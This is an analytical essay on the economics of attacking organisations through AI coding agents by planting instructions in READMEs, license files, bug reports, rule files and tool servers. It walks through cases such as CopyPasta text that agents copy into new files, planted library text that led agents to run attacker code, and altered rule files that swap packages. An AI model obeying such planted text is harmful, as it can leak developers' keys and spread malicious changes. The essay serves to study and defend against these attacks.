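# The Economics of Attacking Organizations That Let AI Agents Write Code

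## What coding agents read, and what attackers can gain from it

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a codebase, writes code, runs commands and installs software with limited human approval. Examples include Cursor, Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot. A developer describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent reads whatever it needs to complete it. Much of that material comes from strangers, because modern software depends on packages that anyone can publish, along with documentation, license files and bug reports that anyone can write.

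An attacker can therefore put text where an agent will read it, worded to make the agent act for the attacker. Such text is a planted instruction. Researchers call the attack indirect prompt injection, "indirect" because the attacker leaves the text for the agent to find instead of addressing the agent directly. Whether the attack is profitable depends first on how much of the text an agent reads is controlled by outsiders, and on what the agent can access while it reads.

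### One task, from request to finished change

Suppose an online shop's customers want their invoices as PDF files, and a developer gives the request to an agent. Before reading the request, the agent loads standing material, including a rule file and descriptions of the tools it may use. The rule file tells agents how to work in this repository (the project's store of code and its history). Colleagues usually write this file, but one also comes with any project that a developer copies from the internet. Many tools connect through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to outside services, and others come as "skills", which are reusable bundles of instructions. The security company HiddenLayer warns in *How Coding Agents Are Changing Application Risk* (2026) that the operator of a remote tool server can change the server long after a customer has approved it.

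The agent then reads the request. If the request is in the project's public issue list, where users report bugs and ask for features, a stranger may have written it or commented on it. The agent next reads the existing code, which may include comments from outside contributors.

The shop has no code for making PDFs, so the agent looks for a package. It searches the web and a public package registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. Each package's publisher chose its name and wrote its description. A human developer would probably take a package that colleagues already use. HiddenLayer argues that agents' broad knowledge makes them more likely to pick packages that the human reviewers have never seen. That is plausible, but the company offers no measurements to support it.

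After finding a candidate package, the agent reads its README (the project's introductory page), its code examples, and perhaps its license and website, all of which outsiders wrote. The agent then installs the package, which becomes a dependency of the shop and usually brings in other packages that neither the agent nor the developer has looked at. Outsiders are now supplying code as well as text. A package may include a script that runs during installation if the developer's settings allow it, and the package's main code runs as soon as the agent starts the tests. The agent receives the test output, including any warnings and error messages that the package's author wrote.

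Finally, the agent submits its work as a pull request, a proposal to merge a change into the project. A colleague or another agent reviews it. The first agent then reads the comments, which anyone can post on a public project, and revises the code.

*Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) draws on 78 studies to catalogue these entry points and ranks attackers by ability. The weakest attacker can only post content, such as an issue, a code comment, or a web page. This attacker can still reach several of the entry points above without access to private repositories or control over the agent's settings.

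### Why the model cannot simply ignore it

A database can keep commands and data apart. A programmer sends it a query with a slot for the customer's name, and the database treats whatever the customer types there as a name. A language model instead receives the developer's request, the rule file, the README and the last error message as one sequence of word fragments, and computes what should come next from the whole sequence. The software around the model adds markers to show where the user's request ends and a file begins, but nothing forces the model to treat the text after a marker only as data. Training makes it do so more often but doesn't guarantee it. Maloyan and Namiot describe this as a merging of code and data in the architecture itself, since both pass through "the same neural pathway".

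AI companies train models to prioritize the operator's instructions over the user's, and both over anything a tool or web page returns. Maloyan and Namiot judge that this reduces attacks but does not eliminate them.

Training a coding agent to ignore every instruction it finds in a file would make it useless, because developers need it to follow many of them. A README gives the command that starts the tests, for example, and a package's documentation specifies which setting has to come first. Strangers write these instructions, so the model has to judge which ones serve the task, and an attacker can write instructions that appear to serve it. In one attack that Maloyan and Namiot describe, text planted in a bug report presented reading private files as a step toward fixing the bug.

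When a chatbot makes this mistake, a person reads the bad answer and may doubt it, but an agent may output a command, which the software around the model, called the harness, carries out. The agent also works in a loop, reading the result of each action before taking the next. Gumbley and Ryan point out in *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain* that this loop can amplify an attack, because a malicious reply from an outside tool becomes part of what the agent reasons from next. A planted text can get the agent to make one harmless-looking download, which can bring in a longer and more specific text.

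### Bad code, bad advice and planted instructions

Accounts of attacks on agents often run together three things that work differently.

Putting malicious code in a package is by far the oldest method. The code might, for example, collect passwords. It runs whether a person or an agent installed the package, so the attack works even if the victim doesn't use AI. Defenders can scan packages for such code, and registries can remove the packages they catch.

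Persuasive text leads an agent to choose a bad package without containing any commands. The description matches words the agent is likely to search for, the documentation is tidy, and the examples fit the task, so the agent misjudges the package while doing its ordinary job of comparing options. The harm still comes from code, though that code may be in a dependency. The PromptMink campaign, for example, used bait packages that looked useful and had no malicious code of their own, but brought in a second package that did.

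An attacker can plant an instruction telling the agent to, for example, copy a file, change a setting or send a key to an outside address. The attack needs no malicious code because the agent carries out the instruction with its own legitimate tools. A scanner built to find malicious code will find only a paragraph of English, perhaps in a license file, where the CopyPasta demonstration put its text.

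Attackers can combine planted instructions with malicious code, for instance by instructing an agent to install a malicious package. The two methods still require separate evidence. Finding many malicious packages on a registry does not prove that agents obey planted instructions, and an agent that resists every planted instruction may still choose a malicious package because of its description. Exposure also differs, since malicious code can steal passwords from a team that uses no agents, while planted instructions have no effect on such a team.

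### What a session can reach

An agent that runs on a developer's computer generally inherits the developer's access. Gumbley and Ryan note that developers need unusually wide access to do their work. The agent can read the company's source code, and often the configuration files and environment variables where developers keep API keys (passwords that let programs use private or paid services), cloud credentials and server login keys. With these, an attacker may be able to move from one laptop to the systems that serve customers.

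Sessions also hold tokens, which let software act as a person on another service. Maloyan and Namiot describe an agent connected to GitHub through a token that gave it access to every repository the developer had authorized, without a check on individual files. Such access can go beyond reading. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a financial-technology startup whose agents worked through staff accounts that could approve and merge changes and suspend the approval rules.

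The right to publish software is the most far-reaching thing an attacker can gain. A developer who maintains a popular package may run the agent on a machine that also holds a token for releasing new versions to a registry. An attacker who steals that token can put malicious code into the next version, and everyone who installs the update receives it. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software or services they already trust.

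Sessions differ greatly in these respects. Some companies run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with few or no keys and limited network access. An agent there may fully carry out a planted instruction and still give the attacker nothing.

### Who would want it

Criminals seeking money want whatever they can sell or spend quickly: login details, cloud accounts where they can run their own programs at the victim's expense, cryptocurrency, or data the owner might pay a ransom for. They tend to care little who owns it.

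Some state groups also seek money. The chief example is North Korea's groups, which mainly target cryptocurrency. State groups that seek money want much the same things as ordinary criminals, but they have salaried staff, can spend months on one target and have little fear of arrest.

Spies look for source code, correspondence and lasting, undetected access. In the SolarWinds operation, discovered in 2020, for example, Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a back door in updates to network-management software and used it to enter American government agencies. Stolen access of this kind has no sale price, so a spy agency may pay for an attack that would bankrupt a criminal.

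Vandals want damage or attention. In 2022 the maintainer of node-ipc, a widely used JavaScript package, added code that overwrote files on computers that appeared to be in Russia or Belarus. The change was a protest against the invasion of Ukraine and made nobody any money.

Researchers attack to show that an attack works. Their reward is a bounty from the affected company, a publication, or customers for the security firm that employs them. They usually stop before doing harm, so a successful demonstration is good evidence that agents can fail but weak evidence that a thief would have profited.

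### How much code agents write, and who checks it

The broadest count comes from GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), the company's annual report on activity across its platform. Agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March. That came to 110 million pull requests, about six times March's volume. Rojas (2026) explains in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that the figure is a minimum, because GitHub can count only the agents it detects. It also doesn't measure the share of lines that agents wrote.

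Outsiders who rely on public traces detect less agent activity. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) looks for the marks that agents leave on public work, and found Claude Code's mark on 17.5% of the public pull requests opened on one day at the end of November. The firm's count across 32 programming languages gave 30.1% for all agents in October. GitHub's internal data deserve more weight, because many agents leave no mark and some of Amplifying's series look broken. Its weekly count for Jules, a Google agent, has dropped from thousands to nine.

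The reported share of code written by AI varies by company. DX, a firm that measures developers' productivity, surveyed more than 500 organizations in the first quarter of 2026, and developers estimated that AI wrote about 30% of their merged code. Google reports that AI generates 75% of its new code, up from 25% in 2024, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. At Spotify, AI writes 73% of pull requests, according to Anthropic's *Q&A* with the company's chief architect. Google and Anthropic sell coding tools and have a reason to publicize high numbers. The DX figure is probably closer to the share at a typical firm, but it predates most of the rise that GitHub recorded between March and September.

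People review well under half of this work, as far as public records show. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski, Bobińska and colleagues, 2026) compared pull requests by agents and by people within the same repositories. About 71% of the agents' pull requests had a review on record, but in 58% of those cases the only reviewers were other agents, so a person reviewed about 30% of the total on record. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites another figure from the same study, that 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no human review on record. Amplifying sampled 268 merged pull requests by agents, all in repositories that belonged to organizations or had at least ten stars (users' bookmarks), and found no human reviewer for 56%. That sample is small, and practice differed sharply from one agent to another. Some changes with no recorded review may also have been reviewed,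 since a maintainer can read a change without leaving a comment. Agents often review people's code alone too. In the Duma study, they were the only reviewers for 53% of the reviewed pull requests that people had written.

Some companies have deliberately reduced human review. When Anthropic released its review agents in March 2026, it said approval was "still a human call" (*Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*). GitHub announced on 1 September that its Copilot reviewer could approve pull requests. In November, Anthropic introduced Claude Ship, which reviews, fixes and approves pull requests under policies that each team sets (TechRepublic, *Anthropic Claude Ship*, 2026). The volume of changes explains much of this. Anthropic merged about 2,500 changes a day in May and more than 30,000 a day in September (Anthropic, 2026). On its Claude Code team, where Claude writes about 90% of the code,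 a classifier decides whether a change needs two human approvals, one or none (Wang and colleagues, *How the Claude Code team does code review*, 2026). Every change still goes through automated tests, a review by agents and a separate security review.

Reviewing the finished change, though, prevents only some of the harm from planted instructions. It can keep bad code out of the product, but it can't stop a key from being stolen while the agent installs a package, hours before anyone opens the pull request. During installation, the only human check is the harness's request for permission to run a command, if the developer has left such requests switched on. Gumbley and Ryan warn of approval fatigue, in which developers who face a rapid stream of output from an agent come to trust it without checking.

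## The attacker's profit equation

An attacker who plants instructions in a software package doesn't know in advance which agents will read them, which will follow them, or whether the agents that follow them can reach anything worth stealing. If the attacker wants money, the campaign makes sense only if the likely takings across all the agents' sessions exceed the cost of setting it up.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, offer a toy model of this decision for a criminal group that cares only about money. An exploit here is a working way to take advantage of a flaw in software:

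value of an attack = profit per exploit × number affected − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

The cost term depends little on how many people use the software. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users is probably cheaper than one for a program with 10 million, but it isn't a thousand times cheaper, so criminals have mostly attacked popular programs.

With planted text, "number affected" hides several steps that can each go wrong. Separating them gives a longer equation:

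profit = N × p × q × V − F

- N, the reach, is the number of agent sessions that read the planted text. Download counts are a poor substitute, because an agent can install a package without opening the file that holds the text.
- p, the obedience rate, is the share of those sessions in which the agent does what the text asks.
- q, the conversion rate, is the share of obeyed instructions that yield something the attacker can sell or steal before someone intervenes. Running agents in a sandbox lowers it.
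- V, the payoff, is the attacker's average gain per converted break-in, after laundering costs and frozen funds.
- F, the fixed cost, is what the attacker spends before the first victim, whatever the number of victims.

The agent obeys in a share p of the N sessions, and a share q of those earn the attacker money, so N × p × q sessions produce revenue. Multiplying that number by V, the average gain from those sessions, gives total revenue exactly, provided that every term describes the same sessions. The result is unreliable if p comes from a laboratory test and V from news reports about cryptocurrency thefts, because the agents that obey most readily may belong to hobbyists with nothing to steal.

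The break-even obedience rate, p*, is the value of p at which profit is zero. Setting N × p × q × V equal to F and dividing gives:

p* = F / (N × q × V)

The lower p* is, the fewer agents need to obey for the attacker to break even. If p* is above 100%, the campaign would lose money even if every agent obeyed.

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) uses a similar equation for cybercrime. It calculates the attacker's profit as reach times yield times average value, minus cost, where yield is the share of attacked users who end up paying. Here p × q replaces yield. Separating p from q is useful because AI companies influence p, mainly through training, while the organization that runs the agent influences q through the keys it lets the agent reach and how quickly anyone notices a theft.

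### An invented campaign

The figures in this example are invented to show the arithmetic. An attacker spends $5,000 on a campaign, and 10,000 agent sessions read the text. One percent of them, or 100, obey it, and 5% of those, or five, lead to break-ins that bring in $2,000 each. The attacker takes in $10,000, for a profit of $5,000. The break-even rate is $5,000 / (10,000 × 0.05 × $2,000), or 0.5% of sessions obeying. At the 1% rate, each session that reads the text brings in $1 on average, so the attacker needs 5,000 sessions to recover the money.

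| | Base example | Lower obedience | Few, rich targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50 |
| p | 1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| q | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| V | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2 million |
| F | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Expected paying break-ins | 5 | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| Expected revenue | $10,000 | $1,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected profit | $5,000 | −$4,000 | $45,000 |
| p* | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

If p falls to 0.1%, only ten agents obey and the attacker expects half a break-in, for an average loss of $4,000. The campaign would need at least three break-ins to make a profit. If sessions succeed or fail independently, the chance of that is about 1.4%, and the chance of no break-in is about 61%.

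Real sessions are not independent, because many of them run the same model. An average p of 1% might mean that every agent occasionally obeys, or that one little-used agent always obeys and the others never do. In the second case, a single update by that agent's maker could end the campaign.

With 50 readers and a payoff of $2 million, the expected profit is nine times that of the base example, but the attacker has a 97.5% chance of getting nothing. A fixed cost (F) of $5,000 is probably too low, since someone has to pick the 50 sessions and get text in front of them. The campaign would still break even, on average, at a fixed cost of $50,000.

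The result is very sensitive to F. If the base campaign cost $50 instead of $5,000, p* would drop to 0.005%, or one reader in 20,000, and almost any disobedient streak in the agents' training would be too little protection. But planted text isn't free, because accounts, infrastructure and the work of turning access into money all cost something. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, warns against treating cybercrime in general as free, since spam would overwhelm all other internet traffic if attacks cost nothing.

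That last step is often the hardest. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so a thief with stolen bank passwords needs "money mules", people who receive the money and send it on by a route that can't be reversed. Mules are scarce, and Herley argues that their number limits the business more than the supply of passwords does. Control of an ordinary computer was worth even less, with infected machines selling for roughly $100 to $180 per thousand on criminal markets. At that price, the 100 obedient sessions in the base example would earn the attacker at most $18. The example depends on developers' machines holding something much more valuable than ordinary machines do.

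The equation also leaves out the cost of looking through worthless hauls. In the base example, 95 of the 100 obeyed instructions yield nothing, but the attacker may not know which until someone checks. At $50 of labor per haul, checking would consume the whole profit. AI makes checking cheaper. Carlini and colleagues searched half a million emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron for passwords. A conventional scanning tool found slightly more than 300, and just under 70% of the items it flagged were right. A language model found more than 600, and over 95% of the items it flagged were right. The search cost $1.50 with the conventional tool and roughly $60 to $100 with the cheapest suitable models of early 2025, still far less than paying people to read the emails.

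### Why targeted attackers usually do worse

Herley (2010) tried to explain why few internet users are harmed in a given year, although most neglect basic precautions. The explanation depends on how an attacker's costs, C, grow with the number of people attacked, N. In a scalable attack such as spam, attacking twice as many people less than doubles the cost, so C(2N) < 2C(N). In a targeted attack, each victim takes labor, so C(2N) = 2C(N).

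One documented spam campaign sent 350 million emails and earned about $2,800. Suppose it only broke even. A targeted attacker who spends an hour on each victim, at the minimum wage, can reach 386 people for the same money, while the spammer reaches about 900,000 times as many. To earn as much, the targeted attacker needs

(yield ratio) × (value ratio) ≥ (reach ratio)

where the first two ratios divide the targeted attacker's figures by the spammer's, and the last divides the spammer's reach by the targeted attacker's.

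Being more persuasive can't close a gap of that size. Jagatic and colleagues, whom Herley cites, made phishing emails 4.5 times as successful by tailoring them to the recipient, raising the success rate from 16% to 72%. Most of the difference therefore has to come from the value of each victim. A targeted attacker needs wealth to be concentrated in a few victims who can be recognized from outside. Wealth often is concentrated. Fewer than 2% of Americans have more than the average, so a targeted attacker passes over nearly everybody.

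Worthwhile targets are hard to recognize when they are rare. In the 2016 paper, Herley considers a case where one target in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one success in 20 attempts to make a profit. To reach that rate, the attacker must find a visible feature that is 500 times as common among the worthwhile targets as among the others.

This argument's order-of-magnitude conclusions are robust, but they depend on personalization requiring human labor. Herley estimates that personalizing each message would have to cost a spammer less than $0.00002 extra, which only full automation could achieve. In *Attack Once, Compromise All?*, Hetzel, Nemes and Müller-Quade (2026) remark that Herley's pessimism about personalization may no longer hold now that AI can do the work.

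Prices from 2025 support a limited version of that remark. In a simulated attack, Carlini and colleagues had a model set up a $500 transfer on a bank's website, which took 11 clicks and 7 form entries and cost about $3 in computing. That is far too expensive to spend on every recipient of a spam email, but cheap if the attacker spends it only on victims already under control. In the base example, tailoring the attack to all 10,000 readers at $3 each would cost $30,000, three times the revenue, while tailoring it to the 100 whose agents obeyed would cost $300.

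### Weaknesses that nobody exploits

Scalable attacks are also often unprofitable. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) notes that 20% of users in one survey had chosen a pet's name or a significant date as a password, yet an estimated fewer than 5% of users lose an account to hijackers each year. The saying that security is only as strong as its weakest link fairly describes one determined attacker facing one victim, but an attacker who tries the same trick on a whole population gets the average result, including the failures.

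Their main example is guessing that people use their dog's name as their banking password. Suppose 1% of people do, and a program can find the dog's name online for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. An attacker can then open one account for every million people tried. If 100 attackers try this, they all open the same account and have to split the money. If the account holds $100, each attacker gets $1 per million people tried, or a ten-thousandth of a cent per person, and the search almost certainly costs more than that.

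Most of the reasons Florêncio and Herley give for unused weaknesses correspond to terms in the profit equation. Too few victims succumb (p), the typical victim has too little to steal (V), rivals take a share (also V), or a bank stops the transfer (q). The equation doesn't include their remaining reason, which is that an attack can be profitable and still go unused because an easier one exists. For example, researchers had shown how to make a European card terminal accept a stolen card without the right PIN, but thieves had little use for the method because European shops also accepted American cards that had no such protection.

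The two papers seem to disagree about failure because they describe different costs. Carlini and colleagues argue that if 10% of attempted exploits fail because the AI imagined a flaw, the attacker loses only 10% of the value. Looking up a million dogs' names, by contrast, costs money for every name, so failures add up. An attacker whose text is already in a package loses nothing when another agent reads it and refuses, unless the refusal alerts someone.

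For coding agents, this implies a threshold obedience rate, which is 0.5% in the invented campaign. Suppose better training cuts the average rate, p, from 1% to 0.4%. A profit-seeking attacker then doesn't launch the campaign, so even organizations whose agents would have obeyed are spared. If p rises above 0.5%, the campaign reaches every organization, because including extra victims costs the attacker nothing. A careless organization may therefore go unharmed for years for reasons that have little to do with its own defenses, then lose that protection because of changes elsewhere.

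The 2011 paper explains facts that were already known and doesn't test its explanation against others. Its argument is strongest when an attack's expected gain and cost are far apart, as with the dog's name, and weaker when they are nearly equal, because modest errors in the estimates can then change whether the attack appears profitable.

### Attackers who reuse what still works

Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, add time to the problem and test the result on data. In their model an exploit is expensive to build and almost free to keep using. Its revenue shrinks as owners patch their machines (install the repair for the flaw). The attacker can build another exploit at any time, but puts it off as long as

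C / (r × M) > [δ / (λ + δ)] × Δθ

Here C is the cost of the new exploit, r is the revenue per machine and M is the number of machines. The patching rate is λ, and δ is the attacker's discount rate, which measures how much less a future dollar is worth than a present one. Δθ is the extra share of machines that the new exploit would compromise. If it compromises only machines that the old one already does, Δθ is zero, and building it is unprofitable at any positive cost.

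The researchers checked this against attacks that Symantec's security software had recorded on more than a million computers over periods of up to three years. Attackers generally used one exploit per software version. About 20% of attacks 1,000 days apart still used the same exploit. The clearest exception involved two flaws in Internet Explorer 7. It fits the theory because the second exploit's code was little more than a rearrangement of the first's, so it took almost no work to write. A similar earlier study, *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), found that an exploit lasted about two years before another replaced it.

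These data are more than a decade old, and the records don't show which attacks came from the same person. The regression explains only about a tenth of the variation in the number of machines attacked. A shortage of people who can write exploits might produce a similar pattern, although Allodi and colleagues think the busy underground trade in exploits counts against that explanation. The broad finding that mass attackers are slow to change tools is better supported than the explanation for it.

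The model predicts that criminals who already make money from malicious packages and stolen passwords will keep using those methods, rather than switch to planted text, until the returns fall. The fact that agents can fail is by itself a weak reason to switch, particularly if planted text would reach the same developers' machines.

Rewriting planted text costs far less than building a new exploit, so an attacker who has adopted the method may change the wording often, as with the cheap second exploit for Internet Explorer. But the old wording may also lose its value faster than an ordinary exploit. Owners can take more than six months to patch 90% of vulnerable machines, according to a study that Allodi and colleagues cite, while an AI company that hosts its own model can change it for most customers at once.

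### Scalable, targeted or both

An attacker can plant text in the documentation of a popular package once, and reaching the thousandth reader costs no more than reaching the first. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) works through a similar calculation for AI systems that trade shares after reading the news. In that calculation, posting one false item costs almost nothing, each extra victim costs $0, and each agent that reads the item places about $16,000 of orders. The attacker's estimated profit from trading ahead of those orders is only about $10 per agent, and the paper treats the full procedure as an upper bound. The attacker can therefore steer much more of an agent's money than they can capture, even when thousands of agents read the same feed.

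It is harder to reach more targets with planted text than with email, though. A spammer can double the audience by using a longer address list, but someone who plants text has to wait for agents to read it, and may need a more useful or better-known package to attract twice as many. The attacker therefore can't simply choose N, even though delivery is nearly free once the package attracts agents.

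Herley points out that scalable attacks are also highly visible, which attracts both defenders and competing criminals. This problem is acute for planted text because anyone who finds it can reuse it to run the same attack. N falls when defenders remove the text, and the attacker has to share V with any rivals who copy it.

A comment on one company's public bug report is closer to a targeted attack. It might reach a handful of sessions, and the attacker has to learn something about the company first. The attacker then has a small chance of a large gain, much as in the right-hand column of the table.

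An attack can also reach many victims and still be tailored to each one. Criminals have traditionally had to choose between the two, because tailoring an attack took a skilled person's time. Carlini and colleagues argue that language models remove the need to choose. In one experiment, they gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, access to five test web servers that ran different software. Working from the same instructions each time, the model altered the login code on all five to record passwords. Its only failure was that it did not restart one of the servers.

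In that experiment the attackers ran the model themselves. With planted text, the victim's own agent could tailor the attack instead. That agent already has context on the project, and the victim pays for its computing. This approach is less reliable for the attacker because someone else's agent may refuse. Planted text is therefore best seen as a scalable way to deliver an attack that may become targeted once it arrives. Herley's requirement that mass attacks be fully automated still applies, but automation now covers work that used to need a person.

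### Where the equation fails

The theory above is about thieves. Carlini and colleagues exclude states on the grounds that they already have the resources they need, and Florêncio and Herley exclude them too. For a spy agency, V has no dollar value. The agency has a budget and several ways to get in, so planted text has to be cheaper, quieter or more reliable than the alternatives. The equation fits North Korea's groups better, but their members are paid whether or not a campaign succeeds, so trying one more method may add little cost.

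A campaign's profit can depend on a single break-in. The five break-ins in the base example average $2,000, but four might bring in $250 each and the fifth $9,000. An attacker who missed the fifth would collect $1,000 and lose $4,000 on the campaign, even though p was the same and the number of successes fell only from five to four. Estimates of V have the same problem because including or leaving out one very large theft can change the average many times over.

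Skewed payoffs also favor attackers who can afford to lose. In the example with 50 readers, 40 separate campaigns would cost $200,000 and produce one $2 million success on average, but there would be about a 37% chance that all 40 failed. A well-funded group might accept that risk, while a lone criminal with $5,000 in savings probably wouldn't, even though the expected profit per campaign is the same. Allodi and colleagues assume attackers are indifferent to such risk, which simplifies the mathematics but fits the group better than the individual.

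Finally, breaking even is too low a bar for someone with other ways to earn money and a fear of prison. If A is the profit from the attacker's best alternative and R is the expected cost of arrest, the obedience rate that makes the campaign worth choosing is

(F + A + R) / (N × q × V)

Florêncio and Herley treat the risk of arrest as negligible for internet attackers, while earlier models they discuss, including one by Schechter and Smith, make capture the main deterrent. The better assumption probably depends on where the attacker lives. Suppose the attacker in the base example could earn $8,000 in the same weeks from ordinary malicious packages, and sees a 1% risk of an arrest that would be as bad as losing $500,000. That risk amounts to an expected loss of $5,000, and the required obedience rate rises from 0.5% to 1.8%. At the assumed rate of 1%, the campaign would still make $5,000 on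 average, but the attacker would do better with the ordinary packages.

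## What it costs to plant instructions in packages, licenses and documentation

In the invented campaign, cutting the fixed cost from $5,000 to $50 made almost any obedience rate profitable, so the real cost matters a great deal. Attackers spend some of it on wording that works and on servers to receive the stolen data, but the largest differences come from what it takes to place the text where agents will read it. Publishing a new package on npm or PyPI is free, while a position of trust inside widely used software can take years to earn. The value of a place depends on how many sessions read the text before somebody removes it.

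Most of the available measurements cover packages with malicious code, because registries and security companies mainly look for code. They are good evidence of what it costs to get a package into a registry, but weaker evidence of how long instructions written in English would stay there.

### New packages and hijacked ones

Publishing a package costs so little that attackers publish them by the thousand. In 2025, one account published more than 150,000 harmful packages to public registries within days, according to SC Media's *Open source malware surges in 2025*. The PromptMink group also treated its malicious packages as disposable.

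Few people notice a new package, though. PyPI alone gains 700 to 800 projects a day, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) scanned new PyPI packages for three months and found 219 malicious ones that nobody had listed before. They drew 39,420 downloads in total, an average of about 180 each, and some of those probably came from mirrors (copies of the registry) and security scanners.

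PyPI usually removes malicious packages quickly once someone reports them. PyPI (2025) handled 66% of malware reports within four hours and 92% within a day. Those times are counted from the report, so a package that nobody reports can stay up for years. *CHASE* (2026) describes one that stole passwords for Amazon's cloud service, stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024 and was downloaded 37,100 times. Copies can also remain on mirror sites after PyPI removes the original. The researchers who found the 219 packages found more than 4,500 malicious ones on PyPI's major mirrors.

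Some attackers remove their own packages before anyone can examine them, so a short lifetime doesn't always mean that defenders got a package taken down. Xygeni's *Risky Business* describes an npm publisher whose first four packages stayed up for 8.5 hours on average and whose last four, in late August 2026, stayed up for 33 minutes.

Taking over a popular package lets an attacker reach many more users, though only for a few hours. Developers install LiteLLM, a Python package that connects software to language models, 15 to 20 million times a week. In early 2026 attackers used a stolen publishing token to release malicious versions of it. PyPI blocked them after 2 hours and 32 minutes, by which time they had been downloaded more than 119,000 times, about 660 times as often as the average new malicious package was in three months. A second hijacked package, Telnyx, lasted 3 hours and 42 minutes.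 Datadog Security Labs' *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) reports that defenders discovered the malicious versions of axios, an npm package with over 100 million weekly downloads, after roughly three hours.

These cases seem to be typical of the hijacks that people catch. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructs 12 attacks that used stolen publishing rights between 2018 and 2026. Waiting one day before installing any new release would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases. The sample includes only attacks that somebody noticed and documented, so it can't show how long unnoticed ones last.

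Nobody has measured the price of the stolen token. LiteLLM's attackers got theirs through an earlier break-in at Trivy, a security scanner. The attackers who hijacked the npm packages chalk and debug in September 2025 needed only a phishing email. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, describes a weakness that would have allowed some takeovers without any theft. GitHub fixed it on 2 October, almost four months after the security company Bloom reported it. The exposed packages had about 10 million downloads in total, an average of fewer than 7,000 each, so most were obscure.

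An attacker who controls a popular package has little reason to plant instructions in it, because malicious code works whether or not an agent obeys. Instructions would be the better choice only if they lasted much longer than malicious code does or reached valuable agent sessions that never run the package.

### Years of work for one back door

The xz backdoor shows how much work an attacker may put into gaining a trusted position in a software project. The xz tools compress files and come with nearly every version of Linux. In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending the project useful patches. Other accounts, probably fake, complained about slow progress and pressed the lone maintainer to share the work. Tan became a co-maintainer and, in February 2024, released a version with a backdoor that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on many servers.

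Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the back door about five weeks later while investigating logins that took half a second too long. By then it had reached mainly test versions of Linux, and nobody has shown that the attacker ever used it.

The attacker's budget is unknown, and nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. If an engineer paid $100,000 a year spent half their time on the work, the 28 months from the first patch to the malicious release cost about $117,000, excluding the cost of whoever ran the other accounts. At the invented campaign's conversion rate and payoff, an attacker would need 1,170 sessions in which the agent obeyed to recover that sum, compared with 50 at a fixed cost of $5,000. One observant engineer could also make the investment worthless by noticing the attack, as Freund did.

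The attack used code and did not depend on AI agents. An equally patient attacker could gain the right to edit a project's documentation, but that would waste a position from which they could ship code. AI has probably reduced the work of writing the patches and emails, but it may do less to shorten the wait for a maintainer's trust.

### Licenses, READMEs and bug reports

Anyone who publishes a package also writes its license and README, so planting instructions there costs nothing extra. The text may also reach agents that never install the package. In tests by the AI Now Institute, text planted in a third-party library led Claude Code and Codex to run an attacker's code when the user had only asked them to assess the library. The models included Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, all from 2026.

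In September 2025 HiddenLayer showed that planted text can get AI agents to copy it into new files. In *Prompts Gone Viral*, Yeung (2025) put text posing as a license, called CopyPasta, in the README of a template project. When asked to build a new project from the template, the coding agent Cursor copied the text into the new project's README and added a harmless line of code that Yeung had chosen. Windsurf, Kiro and Aider also copied the text into new files. Any agent that later reads one of those files may copy the text again, and each extra file costs the attacker nothing.

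This changes how reach works in the profit equation. Suppose each session that reads the text leads, on average, to r further sessions reading a copy. If r is below 1, the spread eventually stops, and the total reach is

N / (1 − r)

where N is the number of sessions that read the original. With 10,000 original readers, the total is 20,000 if r is 0.5 and 100,000 if r is 0.9. If r is above 1, the text keeps spreading until people remove it or it runs out of new projects. The demonstration showed that copying can happen but did not measure r.

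Yeung's evidence comes from a test on a purpose-built project. Yeung also notes that the attack is easy to notice, because it changes many files at once, and that some agents show the copied text to the user. Morris II, an earlier laboratory attack that spread between AI email assistants, did poorly in practice because people usually check emails before sending them. Human review protects code less, since people review well under half of agents' changes.

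In a related real-world attack in 2026, the Miasma worm wrote itself into seven kinds of configuration file, including files for Claude Code, Gemini and Cursor, according to SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code*. Those files run commands automatically when a developer opens a folder or installs packages, so the worm did not need a model to follow its instructions. The attack shows that criminals see agents' files as a way to spread malware, but it is not evidence that agents copy planted text outside the laboratory.

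Planting instructions in a bug report costs as little as planting them in a README, and it requires no package, only a free account and a few minutes. As with other text aimed at one project, agents will probably read it in only a handful of sessions, and it stays until a maintainer deletes it or agents stop reading it. *IssueTrojanBench* (2026) describes tests in which planted bug reports targeted AGENTS.md, the project's rule file for agents. If an agent rewrites that file, the change carries over into later sessions, and deleting the bug report doesn't undo it.

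### Rule files that strangers share

Rule files are an attractive place to plant instructions because developers want agents to obey them. Good rule files take effort to write, so many people download them from public repositories or marketplaces. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) showed in tests that an altered rule file could make agents replace a legitimate package with one the attacker chose. Existing detectors either missed most of the altered files or raised too many false alarms.

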